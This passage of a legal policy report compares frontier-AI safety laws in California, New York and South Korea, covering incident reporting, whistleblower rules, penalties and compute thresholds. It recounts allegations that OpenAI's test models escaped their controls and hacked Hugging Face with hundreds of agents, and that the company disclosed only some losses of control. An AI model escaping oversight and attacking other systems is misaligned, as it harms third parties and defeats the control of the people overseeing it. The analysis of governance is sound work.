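The 15-day deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so companies with weak monitoring get longer to report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A developer that monitored its models closely would have started its 15 days sooner.

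### Internal use and whistleblowers

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. These summaries are confidential too. They give California information about models that may never reach the market, though the developers themselves carry out the assessments and write the summaries.

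SB 53 protects some employees who try to correct a misleading summary. A frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. At a large developer, employees can also report anonymously through an internal channel and receive monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter.

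SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Earlier drafts protected employees generally. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed the coverage.

The effect is real but smaller than that title suggests. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 preserves that right. So an engineer outside the safety team has protection when revealing that the company skipped a test promised in its framework. But if the framework never promised the test, the engineer may have no violation to report, however dangerous the model is. Employees of a company like Birch lose the most from the narrow definition.

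### Penalties, review and federal rules

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. A single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, while the EU's fines can reach 3% of turnover. California's penalties could add up across violations, but the statute doesn't specify whether breaking a promise for six months counts as one violation or many.

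SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the Attorney General might still take action against developers in the lower tier under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions, including the compute threshold and the revenue test, by 1 January 2027. It must consider federal and international thresholds, and align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. As FPF's *California's SB 53* explains, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves that to the legislature.

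SB 53 also allows federal standards to replace its incident-reporting rules. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's, the Office of Emergency Services can designate it as an alternative. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and any failure to do so violates SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them from developers that choose this option. Those developers would still have to publish their frameworks and release reports.

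Congress could override all of SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. The law remained in force throughout 2026 despite President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated Alder and Birch more alike. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Birch could not have avoided that prohibition by leaving a test out of its safety plan.

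"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and a developer might have learned what it meant only in court. Newsom had a different objection. He warned in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That argument applies to any compute threshold, including the one in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

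Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED after the Hugging Face hack that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047, as Pho reports. That month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

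On 21 August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, proposed a stricter California law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Mandatory monitoring would address the weakness in the 15-day deadline, since developers would have to look for incidents as well as report them.

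Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't afford such costs. Legislators could limit the problem by using SB 53's revenue test to apply the new duties only to large developers, but well-funded start-ups would then be exempt.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

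California's first major case over the Hugging Face hack relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office also continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, he told an audience that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

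Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

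The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), it describes the company's response to the subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the hack. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

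One allegation, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, closely resembles a breach of SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks. But breaking an internal rule that the framework never mentioned would not violate that requirement. A breach of SB 53 could still support the claim of unlawful business practices, but the state doesn't need one to argue that OpenAI deceived the public or created a nuisance.

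Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the state is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged violations and to order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. If a nuisance claim succeeded, a judge could decide how securely OpenAI must test its models, which SB 53 leaves to OpenAI's own framework.

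## New York: the RAISE Act as signed in 2025 and as amended in 2026

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 prohibited deploying dangerous models, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. But Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the whole text with one that largely copies SB 53 and omits the prohibition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

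Early accounts of the law often describe the agreed replacement instead of the text Hochul signed. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, although the enacted bill set them at $10 million and $30 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in a client alert, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

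### Which models and companies the 2025 text covered

The bill that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. The cost covered only the final training run, not failed runs. Developers had to calculate it using average US cloud prices when training began, even if they owned their chips.

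The cost condition would have exempted some models above 10^26 operations once computing became cheap enough. Chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% utilisation, need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour. At any lower price, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have been exempt.

A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million and its capabilities were similar to the larger model's. This applied regardless of how many operations its training took.

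The duties applied only to large developers, which were those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but would not have been subject to the duties. The $5 million test therefore mattered mainly for the smaller versions that large developers made of their own models. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

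### The safety protocol and the 72-hour report

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against "critical harm" and against theft or misuse of the model, explain the company's tests in detail, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

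The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. On request, it had to show them a version redacted only where federal law required. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, as far as reasonably possible.

A developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Besides actual critical harm, the definition of a safety incident covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. These other events counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

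### The ban on deployment

A large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required appropriate safeguards to prevent such a risk. The text did not make following the protocol a defence, so Birch, the imaginary Californian developer whose framework promised very little, could have followed its framework in full and still broken the rule on deployment.

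"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, unless the company was using it to develop or evaluate that model, evaluate other frontier models, or comply with the law. A company that used a dangerous model internally to run its business could have broken the ban without selling the model to anyone. Because safety tests were exempt, the ban would probably not have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face hack.

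The act didn't define "unreasonable risk". A court would presumably have weighed the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. If a person used the model to cause harm, the harm counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it.

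Developers didn't need a licence or the state's approval before releasing a model. To enforce the ban, the attorney general would have had to sue, and could have asked for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, a court order that might have kept a model off the market or made the company stop using it. An injunction was probably a greater threat than the fines to a company that had spent more than $100 million on training. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

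The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the power, because the attorney general would have chosen the cases but a judge would have decided them. The objection is stronger for the period before any court had ruled. Companies would have had to guess which risks were unreasonable, and the act gave no agency the power to clarify this through regulations.

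### Eight days in March

The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Law firms published several different dates. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 in one version of its note and 1 January 2027 in another. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave 1 July 2027, which is in neither the original act nor the amendment.

The original act took effect before Hochul signed the amendment. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026), a copy of one section of the original, also gives 19 March as its effective date. LegiList's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026) records the amending bill as enrolled, meaning in its final form after passage, on 20 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. On paper, New York's ban on deploying dangerous models applied for eight days.

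The change of date took effect as soon as Hochul signed the amendment, and neither version has applied since. The state's official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026), now lists only the amended sections, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why Hochul signed a bill she wanted to replace

New York governors can approve a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes, known as chapter amendments, that the legislature will pass later. Governor Hochul objected in her approval memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She said the agreed changes would include published frameworks with standardised criteria. Her objection applies particularly well to the deployment ban, because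 the act did not define "unreasonable".

Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's. City & State (2025) reported that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators won only a handful of changes to strengthen it. She called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Eight days before she signed the bill, President Trump had issued an order against state AI laws, criticising differing state rules. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment, saying it would reduce "patchwork policy".

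When the Senate passed the bill in June, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored it with Assembly member Alex Bores, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. His press release on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), calls it a win despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. It emphasises that New York would go beyond California by creating a dedicated office and setting a shorter reporting deadline.

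The sponsors had gained something over SB 53, but they had given up the deployment ban, injunctions and 90% of the maximum penalties in the bill that both houses passed in June. The remaining penalties were also a compromise, because Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Mondaq.

### What the amendment copied, deleted and added

The full amending text, published by the New York State Legislature, repeals the original article and substitutes a new one.

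| Subject | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Above 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Same |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
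| Harm covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Nearly the same |
| Repeatable test records | Required | Deleted | Same |
| Duty to implement appropriate safeguards | Yes | Deleted | Same |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Deleted | Same |
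| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter: California allows 15 days |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat violations |
| Injunctions | Yes | Deleted | Same |
| Dedicated office, with power to make rules | No | Yes | Added |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Added |

The new compute and revenue tests change who is covered. A start-up that spends $1 billion on training but has little revenue would have been a large developer under the original text, but now has only the lighter duties, without civil penalties, as in California. The new definition of harm is broader in some respects, because it includes harms with fewer casualties and expressly covers cyberattacks.

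New York and California require frameworks and transparency reports on the same subjects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the requirements identical, but New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" those subjects, while California asks how the developer "approaches" them. This wording gives New York a slightly better basis for challenging a vague framework. New York has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

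The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, a fifth of the time California allows, but replaced the original list of incidents with California's much narrower one. Under the original list, OpenAI would probably have had to report something like the Hugging Face hack, because its models broke through the controls around a test and attacked another company without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that this was not evidence of an increased risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the amended definition, it could make the same arguments against reporting as in California.

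New York also keeps more control than California over how developers report. A large developer needs New York's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, while in California it only has to inform the state. If New York accepts a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, developers must still send the state copies of their federal reports, which California's SB 53 doesn't require.

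### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to receive reports and administer the act. The attorney general still has to go to court for the main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and cover the same violations as in California. Because the act leaves remedies under other laws intact, the attorney general might still seek an injunction on a different legal basis, as California has done against OpenAI.

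The office itself can impose penalties for registration violations. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is the one situation in which the act still prohibits deployment, and the prohibition does not depend on whether the model endangers the public.

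The statement must list the developer's names, offices, main owners and contacts. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of at least half. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or it transfers ownership of the model. Failing to file, or to correct false information, costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company in this category. The attorney general could arguably also seek up to $1 million, because the main penalties cover any required document that a developer fails to submit.

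Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The office can issue regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as for information about what happened after an incident. It could also require developers to send it their frameworks. These powers would let the office demand much more information but give it little basis for restoring the deployment ban by regulation.

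### Preparations for 2027

The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

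DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office had also publicised a portal for technology workers who have information about dangerous AI development, which may partly make up for the Act's lack of whistleblower provisions.

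Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) nonetheless lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that file, so the public will no longer need outside estimates to learn whether those companies have crossed 10^26 operations or intend to.

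As in California, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports or internal-use summaries. DIGIT can share them with other public authorities. Its annual reports, which will include anonymised information about incidents, start in 2028. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing the confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

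The federal government could still challenge the act. Trump's order created a task force to contest state AI laws, and a White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States" should not dictate national policy. Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility". At the September announcement, she also said that New York could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system. DIGIT's additional rulemaking powers concern reporting and publication, so requiring developers to install a kill switch would probably take a new law.

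## South Korea: safety duties for high-performance AI

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by presidential decree. The decree adds two conditions unrelated to compute. When the duties began in January 2026, officials believed no model anywhere met all three conditions.

### From the first draft to the final decree

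The Ministry of Science and ICT presented its first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025. Nine days later it published drafts of two notices and five guidelines, which the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) summarises. One notice and one guideline deal with Article 32. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the Act creates the duties, the decree defines their scope, the notice specifies what to document and when to file it, and the guidelines, which are not binding, offer methods, examples and forms.

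The September drafts already contained the 10^26 threshold. In its November release, the Ministry of Science and ICT justified the figure by citing technical progress and practice abroad, particularly the American use of 10^26. An annex to the release also cites the EU's 10^25. The EU figure would have put dozens of existing models over the compute threshold instead of two or three.

Public comments on the draft focused on definitions, transparency, the safety duties and high-impact AI, according to Yoo. The ministry kept the decree largely as drafted, and it took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026.

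### Three conditions at once

According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 24 of the final decree applies the safety duties to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses cutting-edge AI technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

The duties almost certainly apply only to systems that meet all three conditions. Bae, Kim & Lee read the September drafts this way, and Shin & Kim and the US Commerce Department, in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, describe the final text the same way. Some other accounts describe a much wider rule. Baker Botts read the September drafts as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would make compute and risk alternatives. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* also described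 risky systems as a separate group. The law firm Cooley mentions only the compute threshold.

The Korean rule is much narrower than the European one, even apart from its higher threshold. In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to be covered, and the provider has to rebut that presumption. South Korea treats the threshold as the first of three conditions that must all be met, and the other two have no numerical test. A developer could argue that its 10^26 model no longer represents the state of the art because newer models have overtaken it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside Article 32 however capable or dangerous it is, and the ministry, unlike the European Commission, has no power to designate it.

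The threshold is for the total compute used in training, and the ministry's safety guidelines give several ways to estimate that total. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* incorrectly describes the threshold as a computing speed.

### Who has the duties

Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the fullest account of the final rules. The duties apply to the developer that trained the system, wherever that developer is based, if the system may affect users in Korea. A company that only builds a service on someone else's model does not have these duties.

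That company can take on the duties by modifying the model substantially. Eichen's examples include changing the architecture, fine-tuning that alters the model's scope or risks, and "retaining" (presumably a slip for "retraining") at least a third of the parameters. Another example is connecting the model to a high-impact AI system, the Act's term for AI in sensitive fields such as medical care or lending. The Act regulates those systems separately, whatever their training compute. So a firm that builds a covered model into hospital software might take on the frontier safety duties without doing any training of its own. That firm would not meet the EU's test for modifiers, which is a third of the original compute.

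The Act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it. A company that does not provide its model to anyone else therefore probably has no duties under Article 32, though it would have several in California. The Act also exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

### What the developer must do

Article 32 requires a developer to have a programme for managing risk throughout the AI system's life and a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The developer must then submit the results to the ministry.

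The risk programme starts with finding hazards, including errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. Developers are to draw on research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to expose its flaws. In each assessment, they weigh factors such as the severity and likelihood of harm and how well they could manage it. They must document their assessments and update them every quarter.

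A multidisciplinary group that is independent of the development, business and marketing teams must carry out the assessment. The developer then ranks the risks and chooses measures against them, with stricter internal approval for more serious risks. After taking these measures, it must repeat the assessment to confirm that they worked.

These instructions describe the procedure in some detail, but they don't specify how small a risk has to become. If the second assessment shows that the chance of a serious accident has fallen from 10% to 5%, the rules, as Eichen describes them, don't settle whether the developer may continue. The September draft of the safety notice also limited "risk" to technically foreseeable cases. That is reasonable for a duty to plan ahead, but it gives a developer a defence if a model turns out to have an ability that nobody predicted.

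The developer must define what counts as an incident, watch for early warnings, set up a trained response team and report incidents to the ministry. An incident is an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include a major malfunction, a loss of control and the exposure of personal data. As written, this definition is considerably broader than California's, which covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed.

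| Event | Draft notice, September 2025 | Rules in 2026, according to Eichen |
|---|---|---|
| The developer determines that a system meets the conditions | Submit results within three months | Same |
| A modification raises the risk, or a new risk emerges | Submit again within one month | Same |
| A serious safety incident occurs | Report within seven days | Notify within 24 hours, report on the initial response within seven days and on the resolution within 15 days |
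| Nothing changes | Submit every year | Update risk assessments every quarter |

A Korean developer has to report an incident's resolution within 15 days, which may be before it fully understands what happened. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories far longer to submit a final report.

The main filing deadline is weak because the three months run from the developer's own determination that its system qualifies. A developer that never checks could argue that the period never began. One that does check may still release the model first and submit the results weeks later, since Article 32 requires a filing, not prior approval. The results go to the ministry, and the accounts of Article 32 describe no duty to publish them, whereas operators of high-impact AI must post the main points of their risk plans online.

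It is also unclear how much of this detail is enforceable. Eichen warns that the guidelines are a non-binding interpretation of the law, and the account doesn't distinguish what comes from the guidelines from what comes from the notice. A developer that missed a quarterly update could argue that it had only ignored advice, not broken the law.

### Inspections, orders and fines

The ministry can demand data, inspect a company and issue corrective orders. According to Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

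Breaking Article 32 does not alone lead to a fine. Bae, Kim & Lee and IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* list the same three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Cooley also lists refusing an inspection. If the shorter list is right, a developer could refuse an inspection and not be fined for it unless it then disobeyed a ministry order.

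The maximum fine is 30 million won ($20,300 by Jie's conversion), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million under the assumptions used for New York's cost test, or roughly 5,000 times the maximum fine. The Act has no criminal penalties for non-compliance, so a developer that defied a suspension order would face only the same fine.

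By January, the ministry had expanded its grace period of at least a year to cover investigations as well as fines. Officials said they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. The grace period does not apply to serious cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

Lawyers differ on whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim include them, while Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue them. Both can be right, because the grace period is a ministry policy that doesn't change the ministry's legal powers, but the ministry will rarely find anything to correct while it isn't investigating. The developer's duties apply in either case.

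A foreign company without a Korean address or office must appoint a domestic representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative's tasks include submitting the results under Article 32.

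The ministry changed a fourth test for when a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea. Under the November draft, a company would have needed one once the ministry asked it for data about an incident. Under the final decree, the company must already have been fined for disobeying an order. A small foreign developer can therefore go through an entire investigation without having to appoint a representative.

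### What happens to a developer that ignores Article 32

Suppose an American company with no Korean office and revenue of 2 trillion won releases a model in Korea in June 2026. The model meets all three conditions, and the company does nothing to comply with Article 32.

1. It submits no results. No separate rule requires it to tell the ministry when training passes 10^26 FLOP, so the ministry has to learn about the model from a complaint, a news report or an outside estimate.
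2. Until at least 22 January 2027, the ministry investigates only if the case is exceptionally serious. After that it can demand documents and inspect the company. The November draft also let it drop an inquiry if the complaint was made for an improper purpose.
3. If the ministry finds a violation, it orders the company to correct it. The company can then set up its risk programme and submit the results, and it pays nothing for the months in which it had neither.
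4. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won.

The same company may owe another 30 million won if it fails to appoint a representative. The ministry can impose this fine without issuing an order first, so it can punish a missing representative more readily than a missing risk programme. One fine of each kind would total 60 million won (about $40,600), or 0.003% of the company's annual revenue.

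A suspension order would do far more damage than a fine to a company that values its Korean customers. Most large developers would probably obey one, but their compliance would depend more on wanting to stay on good terms with the government than on the penalty clause.

### Whether any model qualifies

Jie reported that the government believed in January that no existing model met the criteria. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for Grok-3 and Grok 4, both more than four times the threshold.

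So the ministry either did not accept those estimates or thought that both models failed one of the other conditions. Neither explanation is very convincing for Grok 4, which was then six months old and had the largest known training run. If Grok 4 did not use state-of-the-art technology, it is hard to see which model did. Officials gave no reasons in Jie's report, and it is unclear whether the ministry still holds this view after the 2026 releases.

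Companies' questions also suggest that Article 32 has had little practical effect. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

### Too narrow or too burdensome

Civil society groups criticized the draft decree for its limited scope and delayed penalties. Most of the objections in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* concern high-impact AI. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis or a bank that uses it to assess loans counts only as a "user" and owes nobody an explanation. The criticism applies even more strongly to Article 32, which covers no existing model and so protects nobody yet. Min makes a similar complaint about the September draft, from a privacy lawyer's perspective,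 in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

In the English version of their ITIF report, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), Kim and Omaar object to the type of duty that compute thresholds trigger. They want officials to replace "box-ticking paperwork" with "meaningful performance standards" by designing tests of whether AI systems achieve defined outcomes. This is an unusual request from an industry-friendly think tank, because a developer could fail such tests, whereas it can satisfy the present rules by following the procedure, whatever its model can do.

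The two criticisms can't both be fully right about the present. If no model qualifies, Article 32 imposes no paperwork beyond checking whether a model does. Any later burden would fall on companies that can afford training runs of 10^26 operations and already do similar assessments for Europe and California. American technology companies seem to have worried more about other parts of the law. The trade association CCIA (2025) summarised its "serious concerns" about the draft as transparency, the scope of high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure, and did not mention the compute threshold.

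The ministry has given both sides much the same answer, that the law is a modest start. It rejected calls to suspend the duties, but promised flexible enforcement, advice and help with the cost of certification. Its draft safety guidelines refer to European and American standards so that companies can reuse their work. To those who wanted more, deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man said that the law had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. This is a fair defence of a low fine in the first year, but a weaker defence of a scope so narrow that officials may learn nothing from applying the law.

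### Proposals to amend the law

The amendments due to take effect in July 2026 did not address that problem. They were mainly meant to promote AI, with rules on public procurement and a wider definition of the groups that need help using it (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026).

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more amending bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One of them, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks an adequate system for high-risk models. Article 32 was supposed to provide that system, but the decree's three conditions exclude models below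 10^26 FLOP. Designation would let the government regulate dangerous models below that threshold.

Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to define in advance what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed to the same gap in November, saying the law does not make clear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident, or how victims would obtain redress (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

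The government's position allows for such changes but not for a slowdown in AI development. In September, as American technology companies debated whether to slow the development of frontier AI, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote that a country trying to catch up could not slow down as a leader might. He wanted to speed up research and industrial use while having safeguards that work, according to 박 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*.

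## United States: investment bans and notices tied to the compute of Chinese models

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850) has applied to American investors since January 2025. It bans some investments in Chinese AI companies and requires investors to report others.

President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023 to keep American investors from helping China develop technology with military, intelligence or surveillance uses. It covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The US Treasury argues in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it, that besides money, American investors bring management help, contacts, access to talent and a standing that attracts other investors.

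### Which companies and deals the rule covers

The rule applies when a US person enters into a "covered transaction" with a "covered foreign person". US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

A covered foreign person is normally a Chinese individual or company that engages in an activity listed in the rule, such as developing an AI system above a compute threshold. A company is Chinese under the rule if it is registered or has its headquarters or main place of business in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It also counts as Chinese if Chinese persons hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power, so a start-up in Singapore can qualify. A holding company outside China can also be a covered foreign person if more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or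 operating costs comes from covered Chinese companies.

Covered transactions include buying shares, forming a joint venture and setting up a new business in China. They also include loans that give the lender a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors, and some investments in foreign funds likely to buy into Chinese technology companies. Licensing, consulting and procurement contracts are generally outside the rule, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

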